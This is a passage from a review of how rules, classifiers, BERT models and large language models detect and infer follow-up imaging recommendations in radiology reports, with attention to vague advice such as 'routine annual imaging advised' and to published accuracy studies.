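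Mammograms may account for some of the gap. Lau and colleagues' collection includes 157,374 of them, and radiologists normally end a mammogram report by telling the referrer when the next one is due. If the software flagged all of these reports, they would contribute 4.8 percentage points to the overall share.

Another part of the difference probably comes from how the reports were counted. Two people read at least 400 of the Boston reports and gave the same label to 97.5%. Software counted the Seattle reports, which average about 14 sentences. At that length, a program that wrongly flagged one sentence in 200 would wrongly flag about 7% of the reports that contain no advice.

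Park and colleagues' count supports this suspicion. They used a different program at the same university, over mostly the same years, and found a recommendation in 12.8% of CT reports, about half the rate that human readers found in Boston. Lau and colleagues' program found advice in fewer than 8% of X-ray reports but 19.9% of reports overall, so its rate for the other reports must have been above 20%. Mammograms may have raised that rate, but it seems unlikely that both programs were counting the same thing.

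White and colleagues' 10.8% is a lower bound for a different reason, because they never read reports in which the recommendations box was empty. Relying on such entries can miss many recommendations. Morton, in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations*, describes a 2026 test at Parkland, a public hospital system in Dallas, in which a language model read 10,000 reports and detected 6.18 times as many scans needing follow-up as the existing manual system.

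### When the report gives no advice

All but one of these definitions start from the radiologist's own words. The largest decision about scope is whether a system should also return the follow-up that medical guidelines recommend when the radiologist gave no advice.

If the impression for the patient with the kidney stone had ended at "Incidental 7 mm nodule in the left lung", with no mention of another CT, a system that copies advice would return nothing, while one that infers advice would look up the rules for lung nodules. The best known come from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists. For a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm, its 2017 guidelines call for another CT after 6 to 12 months. They call for no routine follow-up of smaller solid nodules in low-risk patients, and for a CT at about three months, a PET-CT or a biopsy for larger ones. The guidelines do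 not cover patients who are under 35, have a weakened immune system or already have cancer.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, publishes similar decision trees for incidental findings in other organs. *INFORM-CT* (Tankel, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the one for the liver. Under it, a spot of up to 1 cm needs no further workup in a low-risk patient but needs an MRI in three to six months in a high-risk patient. High risk means cirrhosis, another risk factor for liver disease, or a known cancer of a type that tends to spread to the liver.

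The argument for inferring unstated advice is that radiologists leave a lot out, and for inconsistent reasons. In the Boston study that RSNA describes, whether a finding led to advice depended partly on who read the scan. Kaya and colleagues cite a survey of 834 radiologists in which only 35% to 61% of management decisions for small lung nodules agreed with the Fleischner guidelines. Software that copies the report passes these omissions on to the patient, and its output looks the same as it would for a patient who needed nothing.

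A nurse or a second program can check a copied entry in seconds, because it should match a sentence in the report. An inferred entry has no matching sentence, so checking it means deciding what the right care would have been, which may require facts the report does not contain. For example, the kidney stone patient's report does not mention whether the patient has ever had cancer. If they have, the Fleischner guidelines do not apply, and six months may be much too long to wait.

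Inferred recommendations can also mislead referrers. A referrer who reads "Recommended: chest CT in 6 months" will assume that a radiologist looked at the images and chose that interval. If software produced the line from a rule, no doctor made that judgement, and it is unclear who would be responsible if it proved wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means when a report gives no advice. The radiologist may have overlooked the guideline, known that the patient was too ill to benefit, or thought the finding was obviously harmless. *Quality Management of Pulmonary Nodule Radiology Reports Based on Natural Language Processing* gives the clearest evidence that the last explanation is common. The researchers wrote rules that generated a follow-up recommendation for each of 48,091 reports on lung nodules, and compared it with what the doctors had written. The two matched in 43,898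 reports (91.3%). Matches were least frequent among the 37,049 reports that needed no routine follow-up under the rules, because doctors tended not to write that nothing was needed. When a patient needed frequent or complicated follow-up, the researchers found that doctors rarely left it out or got it wrong.

This result is a reason not to treat every missing recommendation as a gap, but it comes from reports on a single kind of finding with a well-known guideline. Radiologists may be less thorough with findings that have no such guideline, or with a nodule at the edge of an abdominal scan.

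### GPT-4o proposing follow-up in Cologne and Mainz

The most detailed test of inferred advice comes from Kaya and colleagues, radiologists in Cologne and Mainz. They used 100 German-language CT and MRI reports from cancer imaging at two hospitals between October 2023 and June 2024, with 25 each on the head and neck, liver, lung and pancreas. They gave GPT-4o (May 2024 version) the patient's history, the referrer's question and the complete report, and asked for the type and timing of the next scan. A radiology resident with five years' experience and a specialist with eight answered the same question from the same text. Neither GPT-4o nor the two doctors received a copy of the guidelines.

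Two senior radiologists then graded all 300 answers against published guidelines without knowing who had given which.

| Out of 100 reports | GPT-4o | Resident | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exactly right | 57 | 46 | 59 |
| Timing partly right, no likely harm | 39 | 29 | 31 |
| Timing wrong and potentially harmful | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Covered every condition that needed follow-up | 92 | 91 | 80 |
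| Suitable type of scan | 90 | 94 | 95 |

GPT-4o was clearly better than the resident on timing, but its difference from the specialist was not statistically significant. It chose a suitable type of scan slightly less often than either doctor, though this could be due to chance. It did worst on head and neck cases, giving exactly the right timing in 8 of 25, against 16 for the resident and 14 for the specialist. Kaya and colleagues suggest this is because these cancers vary more and medical societies give partly conflicting advice about them. The graders marked 4 of GPT-4o's 100 answers as potentially harmful, including one that ignored a widened aorta. With so few reports, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

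These results are good for a model that is now old, but they only partly answer the central question about inference. GPT-4o received the full report, including the impression, and Kaya and colleagues do not describe removing any follow-up advice the radiologist had already written there. The model could have copied that advice where it existed, so the test mixes extraction with inference in unknown proportions.

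The prompt also assumed that some follow-up was due, which is reasonable for cancer patients, most of whom need regular scans. The study therefore cannot show how often GPT-4o would recommend an MRI for a healthy person with a harmless cyst, and none of the specific grades penalised an unnecessary scan. Unnecessary scans would be the main risk in a general hospital, where most reports need no follow-up.

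### Giving the model the guideline

Models seem to do better when they are given the rules instead of relying on memory. In a study of incidental pancreatic cysts described by Kaya and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the right recommendation in 40% to 42% of cases from its own knowledge. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 92% when the researchers supplied the ACR's flowcharts and tables in a form the model could read, but fell to between 24% and 25% when they supplied passages of the guideline as plain text. The rules for these cysts are branching diagrams, which apparently stop making sense when flattened into paragraphs.

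That 40% seems to conflict with Kaya and colleagues' results for the pancreas, where they counted GPT-4o's timing as right or partly right in 24 of 25 cases without any guideline. Much of the difference probably comes from the marking, because the timing was exactly right in only 15 cases. Lung nodules are easier for the models. In a study of 1,009 chest CT reports that Kaya and colleagues cite, GPT-4o-mini followed the guideline in 92.8% of cases and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0-Turbo-8K in 94.6%, with harmful advice in at most 3.5%.

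*INFORM-CT* derives recommendations from the CT scan instead of the report. Tankel and colleagues, most of them at GE Healthcare, had GPT-4o convert the ACR's guideline documents for the liver, pancreas and kidney into decision trees. Claude 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, then wrote a program for each tree. The program outlines and measures any mass on the scan, uses an image-reading model to judge features such as whether the mass looks suspicious, and follows the tree to a recommendation.

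The program reached the expected recommendation in 63% of 168 liver scans, 60% of 98 kidney scans and 41% of 188 pancreas scans. Choosing at random would have given 10%, 17% and 7%. In one failure, it correctly measured three benign liver masses, the largest about 2 cm across, but classified them as suspicious and recommended imaging that the patient did not need.

Tankel and colleagues produced the "expected recommendation" by giving GPT-4o the radiologist's report and having it pick the best-fitting path through the tree. They do not report that a radiologist checked its choices. The percentages therefore measure how often a program reading the images agreed with a language model reading the report. Because every answer had to be a branch of the tree, the answer key could not include any advice in which the radiologist deliberately departed from the ACR's rules.

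### Finding what needs action without saying what to do

Some systems only flag findings that probably need action and leave the choice of action to a doctor. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had two medical residents classify the lung, liver, kidney, pancreas, thyroid and adrenal masses described in 400 Seattle reports as not incidental, incidental but harmless, or incidental and in need of follow-up. The residents judged by the nature of the finding, so a simple benign cyst needed no follow-up.

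The best single model was GPT-OSS-20B, with an F1 of 0.79 averaged over the two incidental groups. The residents' agreement with each other was 0.76 on the same measure. The older type of model, trained on labelled examples, reached at most 0.70. For GPT-OSS-20B's result, the researchers had already marked each mass in the text and stated which organ it was in, so a hospital would need another program to do that first. Combining several of the best systems by majority vote raised the score to 0.90.

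The researchers started with 41,833 reports that seemed to describe a new mass in one of the six organs of a patient not being scanned for cancer. They drew the 400 test reports from the 19,690 in which a program had found a follow-up recommendation. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would do on the other 22,143, where inference would matter most because the patient had a new mass and the report apparently contained no advice. Many of those masses must have been harmless cysts, but a hospital would want to know how many were not.

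The London work on PET-CT reports did include reports without advice, and it shows how much "needs action" depends on the patient. The researchers adapted guidance from the ACR and Britain's Royal College of Radiologists to people with lung cancer. Emphysema, a form of lung damage that is common in these patients, counted only if the radiologist called it severe, though even moderate emphysema would be an important finding in a healthy 40-year-old. Two specialists who labelled the reports from the second hospital agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

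The share of reports with a finding that needed action also differed between the two hospitals, at 39% and 62%. The second hospital's reports were longer, so its radiologists may simply have written down more. A rule that treats a mentioned finding as needing action will therefore flag more patients at hospitals where radiologists write more, just as software that extracts stated recommendations flags more patients whose radiologists make them often.

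A hospital can use a model both to copy recommendations from reports and to infer unstated ones, provided it keeps the two apart. Kaya and colleagues envisage a tool that proposes follow-up to the radiologist, who then only has to confirm it. If that happens before the radiologist signs the report, the referrer sees only the accepted proposals, as ordinary written advice. For reports that are already signed, an inferred recommendation can go into its own field, with the sentence that describes the finding and the name of the guideline, so that the referrer can see that no radiologist recommended it. Researchers could then also score copied advice against the report and inferred advice against the guideline, so that good results on one would not hide poor results on the other.

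## Ambiguous wording: the case of "routine annual imaging advised"

Even software that only copies advice has to handle advice too vague to act on. One of the two sample answers in CLEAR's recommendation prompt is "routine annual imaging advised", which omits the type of scan and the part of the body, so nobody could book a scan from it. "Annual" gives the interval between scans, but not when the first is due or when they should stop. "Routine" may mean that the matter is not urgent, or that the patient should keep having the same checks as other people of the same age, so a reader cannot tell whether the radiologist saw something that needs watching.

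The missing end date can matter as much as the missing scan type. In *Choosing Wisely in Radiology*, Manos, Green and colleagues (2026) advise Canadian doctors against further imaging of solid lung nodules that have not grown for more than two years. Yearly scans of such a nodule should stop after the second one, but a scheduling program given no end date would keep requesting them.

### Surveillance, screening or a stock phrase

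There are at least three things the radiologist could have meant, and each calls for something different from the person who books scans.

| Reading | What the radiologist means | What a scheduler would do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of this finding | Scan this abnormality every year to see whether it changes | Book a scan for 12 months' time, note the finding it is for, and contact the patient if it does not take place |
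| General screening | Nothing here needs special follow-up, so the patient should carry on with the usual checks | Book nothing extra, but make sure the patient is in the screening programme |
| Stock phrase | Nothing about this patient in particular, because the sentence came with the report template | Book nothing, or ask the radiologist if the report also describes an abnormality |

The scheduler does more harm by mistaking surveillance advice for screening advice, because nobody then monitors the abnormality, and the patient may not even qualify for a screening programme. The reverse error gives a healthy person an unnecessary scan and perhaps a few letters about being overdue.

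When a patient is already under regular review, "routine annual imaging advised" may refer to scans that are already planned. *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations* covers 283 radiology reports on people with sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue. Only 97 reports contained a recommendation, and about a third of those simply advised regular follow-up on the existing surveillance schedule. A scheduler who read the phrase in such a report should look for the existing appointment instead of making a new one.

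CLEAR's design favours reading "routine annual imaging advised" as surveillance of a condition. CLEAR extracts advice one condition at a time, so a model that returns the phrase also links it to a condition. If the radiologist meant ordinary screening, that link is false, and in a report with three positive conditions the model might make the same error three times.

Jiang and colleagues use the phrase again in CLEAR's urgency prompt, as the example of "long-term" follow-up. The example of "short-term" is a chest X-ray in one to two weeks. The prompt sets no boundary between the two, so a CT in 3 months could go in either group. The model must choose "immediate", "short-term", "long-term" or "N/A". Because "N/A" is for reports that do not mention the matter, no option fits advice whose timing is unclear. "Long-term" is correct if the annual imaging is surveillance. If it is screening, the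 condition itself needs no follow-up, and "N/A" would be better.

The urgency prompt also asks whether the condition "requires" follow-up, not whether the radiologist recommended any, so a model might answer from its own medical knowledge. CLEAR does not score urgency, so how often models make either mistake is unknown.

### What mammograms do to the figures

Software that counts routine advice as a recommendation can flag almost every mammogram report. Lau and colleagues ran their software on 3.3 million reports from the University of Washington's hospitals, and it found a recommendation in 98.7% of the mammogram reports. The paper's example is "Normal interval follow-up is recommended in 12 months." The patient should come back, but the radiologist is mainly telling the referrer that nothing needs attention. The sentence does not fit the researchers' own definition of a recommendation.

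Mammograms account for nearly a quarter of the reports with a predicted recommendation, and without them the overall share falls from 19.9% to 16.0%.

Their effect on timing is larger. The software found a time frame in 29% of all recommendations, but almost two-thirds of those time frames came from mammogram reports. Outside mammography, there were about 14 time frames for every 100 recommendation sentences. A hospital that applied the 29% figure to its CT and MRI reports would expect about twice as many time frames as it was likely to get.

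Lau and colleagues also compared the advised dates with the patients' later scans. Mammograms made up 70% of the reports in this analysis, and 61% of them were classified as late. The only categories were early, late and no follow-up, so a woman who returned a week after her 12 months were up counted as late, though a week's delay is hardly a lapse in screening. White and colleagues allowed a margin of a third of the advised interval on either side.

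Studies of vague wording tend to exclude advice about routine imaging. White and colleagues excluded mammograms. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Outpatient Radiology Report Recommendations* (Kavandi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) excluded routine surveillance, such as that of lung nodules. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* (Guenette, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) excluded breast imaging because its reports use distinctive language. These studies are still the best evidence on unclear advice, but they are a poor guide to how people handle a phrase like "routine annual imaging advised".

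### Other kinds of vague advice

Guenette and colleagues, at a Boston hospital, defined a complete recommendation as one that gives the type of scan, the time frame and the reason. They sorted unclear recommendations into four categories. Ambiguous advice is a general statement such as "continued follow-up" or "could be performed", and conditional advice has an explicit "if" or "when". The other two categories are advice that offers more than one type of scan, and remarks that a different scan would have been more useful than the one ordered.

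Of 336 consecutive recommendations from October 2019, 14% were complete, 59% were ambiguous and 20% were conditional. "Routine annual imaging advised" would be incomplete because it doesn't specify the type of scan or the reason for it, and it would probably be ambiguous too.

| Form | Example | What the wording leaves open | Likely software error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Consider CT"; "MRI may be helpful" | How strongly the radiologist advises the scan | Turns it into a firm request, or drops it |
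| Open condition | "CT if clinically indicated" | Whether the advice applies to this patient | Leaves out the condition |
| Missing time | "Short interval follow-up" | When the scan is due | Supplies a date of its own |
| No action named | "Attention on follow-up" | Whether anyone should order anything | Creates a new order |
| Choice of scans | "Follow-up brain CT or MRI recommended" | Which scan to book | Creates two orders |
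| Implied advice | "MRI would be a better test" | Whether the radiologist wants the scan done | Misses it |

These forms have no firm boundaries. Guenette and colleagues classify "as clinically indicated" as ambiguous wording, while White and colleagues count "consider" as a kind of condition. One group's 59% and the other's 24.6% therefore cover overlapping categories, and neither can be used to confirm the other.

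A recommendation can also be complete but still ambiguous. One radiologist in Guenette and colleagues' sample wrote that small nodules "may be reassessed on subsequent chest CT scan in 3-6 mo". Software can extract the scan, the time and the reason from this sentence, but not whether the radiologist thinks the scan is necessary.

The condition "if prior imaging cannot be obtained for comparison" is useful because the referrer, or a program with access to the archive, could check it. "If clinically indicated" adds almost nothing, because a doctor should not order a scan that is not indicated.

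The length of a "short interval" depends on the finding. The short-term example in CLEAR's prompt is one to two weeks. In an example from Guenette and colleagues, a radiologist asks for a chest X-ray in 6 to 8 weeks to see whether a probable pneumonia has cleared. The Fleischner guidelines' shortest interval for a large solid lung nodule is about three months. A program that replaced "short interval" with any one of these intervals would be wrong for most patients.

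Recommendations with no time frame are more common, and the evidence on what happens to them conflicts. Guenette and colleagues cite earlier research in which recommendations with a stated interval were three times as likely to lead to the scan. White and colleagues found the opposite, with clinicians settling 91.6% of the recommendations without a time frame and 79.6% of those with an explicit one.

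The difference in the White study seems to come from how far off the scan was. Clinicians settled 87.4% of recommendations due within a year. The rate was lowest, at 76.1%, for those due in a year or more, which include yearly imaging. When the radiologist gave no time, most of the follow-up that took place happened within 30 days. Kavandi and colleagues also found faster follow-up when no interval was stated, with a median of 21 days compared with 82.5 days when one was. Radiologists who leave out the time often seem to mean "now", so software should not rank undated advice last.

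"Attention on follow-up" is different again because the radiologist is not requesting a new scan. If the next scan is already booked, the advice should be attached to it as a note. If none is booked, the advice has no effect unless somebody orders one. Park and colleagues could exclude such reports from their study, but a hospital still has to care for the patients.

### How referrers read hedged advice

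Gunn, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations within the Radiology Report*, surveyed 229 primary care physicians at their institution, and 100 replied. Of those, 94% felt a medico-legal obligation when a radiologist made a recommendation, and 58% felt less obligated if the radiologist added qualifying language. Software that shortens "could consider CT" to "CT" therefore puts more pressure on the referring doctor than the radiologist did.

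Recommendations that leave the decision to the referrer are also followed less often. *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate (2015)* describes 1,316 outpatient chest X-ray reports from 2008 in which the radiologist recommended a chest CT. In 39.4% of them, the recommendation depended on the referrer's judgement. Of these patients, 45.8% had the CT within 90 days, compared with 67.8% of those whose radiologist recommended it outright.

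Among patients who had the CT, clinically relevant findings were about equally common in both groups, and the difference in cancers was not statistically significant either (P = 0.08). Soft wording therefore doesn't prove that a finding is harmless, and a program that ignored "consider" would miss useful advice. However, the comparison covers only patients who had the scan. Referrers may have chosen the more worrying cases from the softly worded group, in which case the patients who never had a CT were at lower risk.

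In White and colleagues' records, referrers do seem to use the discretion that hedged wording gives them. Of the 45 recommendations that clinicians judged unwarranted, 40 carried a condition or qualifier. This discretion makes conditional advice hard to track by computer. Test and appointment data were enough to confirm 85.3% of the settled unconditional recommendations but only 63.2% of the settled conditional ones. A tracking program that relied on those data would list as overdue many patients whose doctors had already made a decision.

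It is less certain that radiologists and referrers understand the individual words differently. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, asked 33 radiologists and 67 other respondents to rate, as a percentage, the diagnostic confidence conveyed by each of 36 words and phrases. The two groups disagreed about ten, including "consider" and "recommend". But a confidence percentage is an odd measure for words that advise an action, and the list of disputed phrases in the later journal version of the survey contained neither word.

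In *To Call or Not to Call* (Chadalavada, Cook and colleagues, 2014), 86% of the referrers who answered the question wanted follow-up advice to include both a type of scan and a time interval. Only 79 of the 433 providers invited took part, and those with strong views were probably more likely to reply. Guenette and colleagues also mention hearing frustration with unclear advice in their own discussions with referrers.

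### Why trained readers disagreed in Washington

Doctors who label reports have the same difficulties. In the study by Lau and colleagues, agreement between readers fell from an F1 of 0.974 in the pilot to 0.59 on the second collection, where the kappa was 0.43, less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

The task had also changed. The pilot readers marked sentences in untouched reports, while the second pair corrected the output of an earlier program. The researchers had tuned that program to favor recall (0.90) over precision (0.35), so about two out of three of its suggestions were wrong. Readers who are busy rejecting bad suggestions may skim the unmarked sentences, which would explain why the pair overlooked so much of the advice that the program had missed.

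The second collection of reports was also more varied. It covered ten types of examination, including mammograms, whereas the pilot had only CT, X-ray and MRI reports plus ten ultrasounds. The readers could therefore encounter "normal interval follow-up" sentences, which the pilot pair never had to classify. Lau and colleagues do not report a second score for sentences, so it is unclear how much their tighter labelling rules helped.

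Guenette and colleagues found much better agreement on a different question. Two radiologists sorted 247 recommendations by the categories described above, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.94 for every category. Both had helped design the categories, which must have made the task easier, and a program had already found the recommendations for them. Still, people seem able to agree fairly reliably that a piece of advice is vague, even where they might disagree about what to do with it.

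### What can be done about it

The easiest fix is to instruct the model in the prompt to record a return to normal screening as screening, to keep every condition, and never to supply a time that the radiologist left out. Results in CLEAR suggest that such detail may help small models. Llama-3.1-8B did far better at extracting locations than recommendations, and the location prompt, unlike the recommendation prompt, included radiologist-reviewed lists of typical words for each condition. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the lists may not explain the gap.

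No rule can restore information that the radiologist left out. If a chest CT report describes a single nodule and ends with "routine annual imaging advised", a model can reasonably guess that the radiologist wants another chest CT, but the hospital should store that as an inference. Guenette and colleagues conclude that software that reads free text is unlikely to be fully effective at tracking recommendations unless radiologists also use a form that requires the details and adds them to the report. They wrote this before hospitals had today's language models, but newer models can't recover missing details either.

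An "unclear" category would let the software record this ambiguity. CLEAR has one for whether a condition is present, but not for recommendations. If the category covered every incomplete recommendation, it would include 86% of the advice in Guenette and colleagues' first sample, and someone would have to sort through it by hand. Marking each field separately works better. For "routine annual imaging advised", the entry would record "every year" for frequency, "not stated" for scan type, body part and start date, and "unclear" for whether the advice is surveillance or screening.

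Jiang and colleagues' human labellers worked similarly when they judged whether a condition was present. They chose one of five degrees of certainty and separately noted whether the report mentioned the condition at all. The researchers had found that some radiologists answered "uncertain" much more readily than others, so a hospital should expect the same variation among people who check an "unclear" pile.

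Keeping the radiologist's sentence next to the extracted fields takes almost no effort and protects against most of the errors in the table above. The referrer sees "may consider" even if the software has recorded only "CT". Quoting the source can also expose mistakes. Park and colleagues required GPT-4o to support each decision with direct excerpts from both reports. In the case of the spots in the spleen, its explanation was all about pneumonia, so anyone who read it could see why it had accepted the wrong scan. The stored sentence helps only if someone reads it, so it is no safeguard when a program books scans automatically.

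Only the radiologist knows what an ambiguous recommendation meant, and the best time to ask is before the report is signed, while the images are still on the screen. In the study by Kavandi and colleagues, the median time to follow-up was 28 days with direct contact and 70 days without it, though radiologists presumably call about the more urgent findings. Guenette and colleagues' first 336 recommendations came from four days of work, and 198 of them were ambiguous, so asking about each one would mean about 50 queries a day at one hospital. It makes more sense to ask only when the report describes a possibly serious abnormality and the advice could mean either surveillance or nothing.

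Clearer reporting prevents the ambiguity, but radiologists change their habits slowly. The Boston hospital introduced a separate, optional tool in which radiologists had to enter the type of scan, the time frame and the reason before sending a recommendation to the referrer. A year after the rollout, the share of complete recommendations had risen from 14% to 46%, including those that were complete only in the tool.

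The reports improved less. Only 25% of recommendations were complete in the report text, and 55% were still ambiguous, which was not a significant change. Even among recommendations that radiologists had filed in the tool, 29% were worded ambiguously in the report, so software that reads only the report could extract a vague version of advice that was firm in the tool.

Manos and colleagues try to change what radiologists write. Six radiologists and two lung specialists voted in two rounds on advice for Choosing Wisely Canada, a national campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. One of their four recommendations is that radiologists who report an incidental lung nodule on CT should always give specific follow-up advice, even if the advice is that no follow-up is needed. Manos and colleagues argue that unclear reports harm patients by leading to both too much and too little investigation,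 and they expect online access to results to make patients more anxious.

"Routine annual imaging advised" would not meet this standard, but "no routine follow-up needed" would. The standard would also make missing advice easier to interpret, because a report that gave no advice about a nodule would have left something out, not hinted that the nodule is harmless. However, it covers only lung nodules on CT, and it is too new for anyone to know whether radiologists will follow it.

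A report can recommend a specific scan and still leave the decision to the referrer. The two aims in McCoubrie's review are wording that referrers act on and room for them to disagree. These aims conflict over how firmly to advise a scan, but not over which scan it is or when it is due. With wording such as "Consider a chest CT in 12 months to check the nodule", the referrer can still decline, and a scheduler would know what to book if the referrer agreed.

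## How systems detect recommendations: rules, trained classifiers and language models

Detecting a recommendation means deciding whether a report, or a sentence in it, contains one. Working out which scan the radiologist wants, and by when, is a later step. Researchers have used four kinds of method: hand-written rules, classifiers that count words, neural networks trained on labelled reports, and large language models that follow written instructions. Each must catch sentences like the one in the kidney stone report, "Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months", and ignore similar sentences that contain no recommendation.

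### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest rule flags a report if an imaging term appears near an action term. iSCOUT, the search tool that Carrodeguas and colleagues compared their own classifiers against, applies this rule using a list of each kind of term. In their example, "Follow-up chest CT is recommended in 12 months", the action term is "follow-up" and the imaging term is "chest CT". The sentence from the kidney stone report should match too, if "recommend" is on the action list.

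A regular expression is a stricter search pattern that specifies which words may appear, in what order and how far apart. The team at Northwestern Medicine wrote 14 of these patterns after reading 200 reports, and none of them matches the kidney stone sentence. One matches "CT" followed shortly by "recommended", so it catches "Chest CT is recommended" but not the same advice with the verb first. Another accepts "recommend" before the test, but only for a biopsy, tissue sampling or an MRI.

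The table applies a plain two-list rule and the 14 patterns to that sentence and four variations on it.

| Sentence | Recommends a scan? | Two-list rule | Northwestern's patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months" | Yes | Flags it | Miss it |
| "Chest CT is recommended in 6 months" | Yes | Flags it | Flag it |
| "The nodule should be rechecked in 6 months" | Yes, by implication | Misses it | Miss it |
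| "No follow-up chest CT is recommended" | No | Flags it wrongly | Flag it wrongly |
| "Stable on follow-up chest CT" | No | Flags it wrongly | Ignore it |

A designer can add a check for "no", but then has to decide which words the "no" applies to. In "No fracture, chest CT recommended for nodule", it applies only to the fracture. One of Northwestern's patterns also matches "concern for tumor", which describes a finding and names no action.

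The patterns made no errors on the 200 reports the team used to write them. On 10,916 other reports, they found 74% of those with a relevant recommendation, but only 45% of the reports they flagged contained one, for an F1 of about 0.56. The team attributes the errors to misspellings, extra sentences between the finding and the advice, and the many ways to phrase a recommendation.

The patterns would have been less precise in daily use. Northwestern had deliberately enriched its labelled collection with reports that contained recommendations, so 17% of the test reports had one, compared with about 5% of the hospital's ordinary reports. If the patterns made errors at the same rates on ordinary reports, only about 18% of their flags would be correct.

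Rules need no training data, and anyone can see why a rule flagged a report. But an expert has to write them and update them as radiologists' habits and reporting guidelines change. They also work poorly at other hospitals, because each pattern is based on how one group of radiologists writes.

### Classifiers that count words

A trained classifier learns from reports that people have labelled as containing a recommendation or not. Older classifiers turn each report into a list of word counts, usually giving less weight to words that appear in almost every report. They then learn how strongly each word indicates a recommendation.

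Logistic regression, one of these methods, adds up the weights of the words and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting score is −3.0 and that the classifier has learned weights of 2.5 for "recommend", 0.5 for "CT" and 1.5 for "months". For the kidney stone sentence:

score = −3.0 + 2.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.5

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82

The classifier flags the sentence because the probability is above one half. If "follow-up" has a weight of 0.8, "Stable on follow-up chest CT" scores −1.7, which gives a probability of 0.15. The classifier therefore correctly does not flag this mention of a past scan, which the two-list rule wrongly flagged.

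Negation is harder. "No" is common in radiology reports, in phrases such as "no fracture", so it is weak evidence about whether a report gives advice and gets a weight of perhaps −0.3. "No follow-up chest CT is recommended" then scores 0.5, and the classifier wrongly flags it as a recommendation with a probability of 0.62. The usual remedy is to count short phrases as well as single words. If "no follow-up" has its own weight of −2.5, the score drops to −2.0 and the probability to 0.12. The classifier can learn that weight only if the phrase occurs often enough in the training reports, and a verb missing from those reports, such as "rechecked", adds nothing to the score.

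An early classifier of this type, by Yetisgen-Yildiz and colleagues in Seattle, reached a precision of 0.662 and a recall of 0.885, for an F1 of 0.758, according to *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases*. The result suggested that including the section a sentence comes from in the input improves classification.

Carrodeguas and colleagues compared several methods on the same 1,000 Boston reports from 2016, training on 850 and testing on the other 150. They used only the impression where they could. The support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the two groups of reports by the widest margin, did best.

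| Method | F1 on 150 test reports |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.75 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.71 |
| iSCOUT | 0.71 |

This study's test was too small to establish that simple classifiers beat neural networks, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. The support vector machine's precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.82 would result from finding 14 of 17 recommendations and raising 2 false alarms, so only a handful of reports separates the best system in the table from the worst. The researchers also note that the limited computing power of their 2015 laptop may have held the neural network back.

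The study is more useful as a guide to training a word-count classifier. Scores levelled off after 500 to 700 training reports, which one person could label in a few days. Tuning mattered a great deal. With its default settings, the support vector machine had an F1 of 0.0, although it ranked reports well (an area under the curve of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). With so few positive reports, it had apparently learned to flag none.

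### Neural networks trained on labelled reports

A word-count classifier treats "follow-up" as the same word wherever it appears. BERT, a neural network that Google introduced in 2018, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. It therefore represents "follow-up" differently in "stable on follow-up" and in "follow-up is recommended". Google trained BERT on more than 3 billion words of general text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. A hospital can then fine-tune BERT for its own task by continuing the training on a much smaller set of labelled reports.

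Nooshin Abbasi and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston labeled 7,560 radiology reports for recommendations for additional imaging. According to Morton's *AI model identifies reports recommending additional patient imaging*, a panel of six radiologists and referrers first read reports and listed which statements should count, such as "Recommend short interval follow-up", and which should not. Two people then used the list to label all the reports, about 10% of which contained a recommendation.

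On 1,260 test reports from the hospital that supplied the training data, the BERT model had a precision of 94.4%, a recall of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.964. An older word-count classifier had an F1 of only 0.672 on the same reports. If that classifier was the support vector machine by Carrodeguas and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital, its earlier score of 0.85 was partly due to luck or an easy test set. BERT's advantage was large, but the panel's list had also made the question unusually clear.

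*Machine learning process flags actionable reports in radiology department* found that BERT was only slightly better than older methods at a vaguer task, identifying "actionable" reports. BERT scored 0.51 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, against 0.46 to 0.48 for the older methods. Adding information from the order form raised BERT's score only to 0.52.

Neural networks generally need more labels than word-count classifiers. Nurses on light duty at Northwestern labelled 36,385 reports, and three nurses had to read each one. About 90% of the first 20,000 reports contained nothing relevant, so the team trained a quick classifier to find reports that were more likely to contain a recommendation and had the nurses label those as well.

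Because of that shortcut, rare findings made up a much larger share of the training data than of real reports. The team suspects that this is why its adrenal gland model raised so many false alarms. Northwestern switched off the adrenal alerts in February 2021, two months after launch.

For its second generation of models, the team took RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and trained it further to predict hidden words in more than 10 million of the team's own reports, which required no labels. After fine-tuning, the lung model found 82.2% of the reports with lung follow-up and correctly excluded 99.5% of the rest, compared with 84.6% and 90.2% for the previous lung model.

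The difference in the second figure matters most. If 5% of reports qualify, about 31% of the older model's flags would be right, compared with about 90% of the newer model's.

### Language models that follow instructions

A large language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, needs no labelled reports for training, only a prompt. For the kidney stone report, a minimal one might read:

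> Does this impression advise arranging another scan? Do not count scans already done or booked, or advice against a scan. Answer yes or no.

A language model can recognise "the nodule should be rechecked in 6 months" as a recommendation without having seen that wording in a labelled report, and it can usually classify "no follow-up chest CT is recommended" correctly as not recommending a scan. Its typical errors differ from those of the older methods. It may answer from medical knowledge instead of the report, or apply an instruction more strictly than its writer intended.

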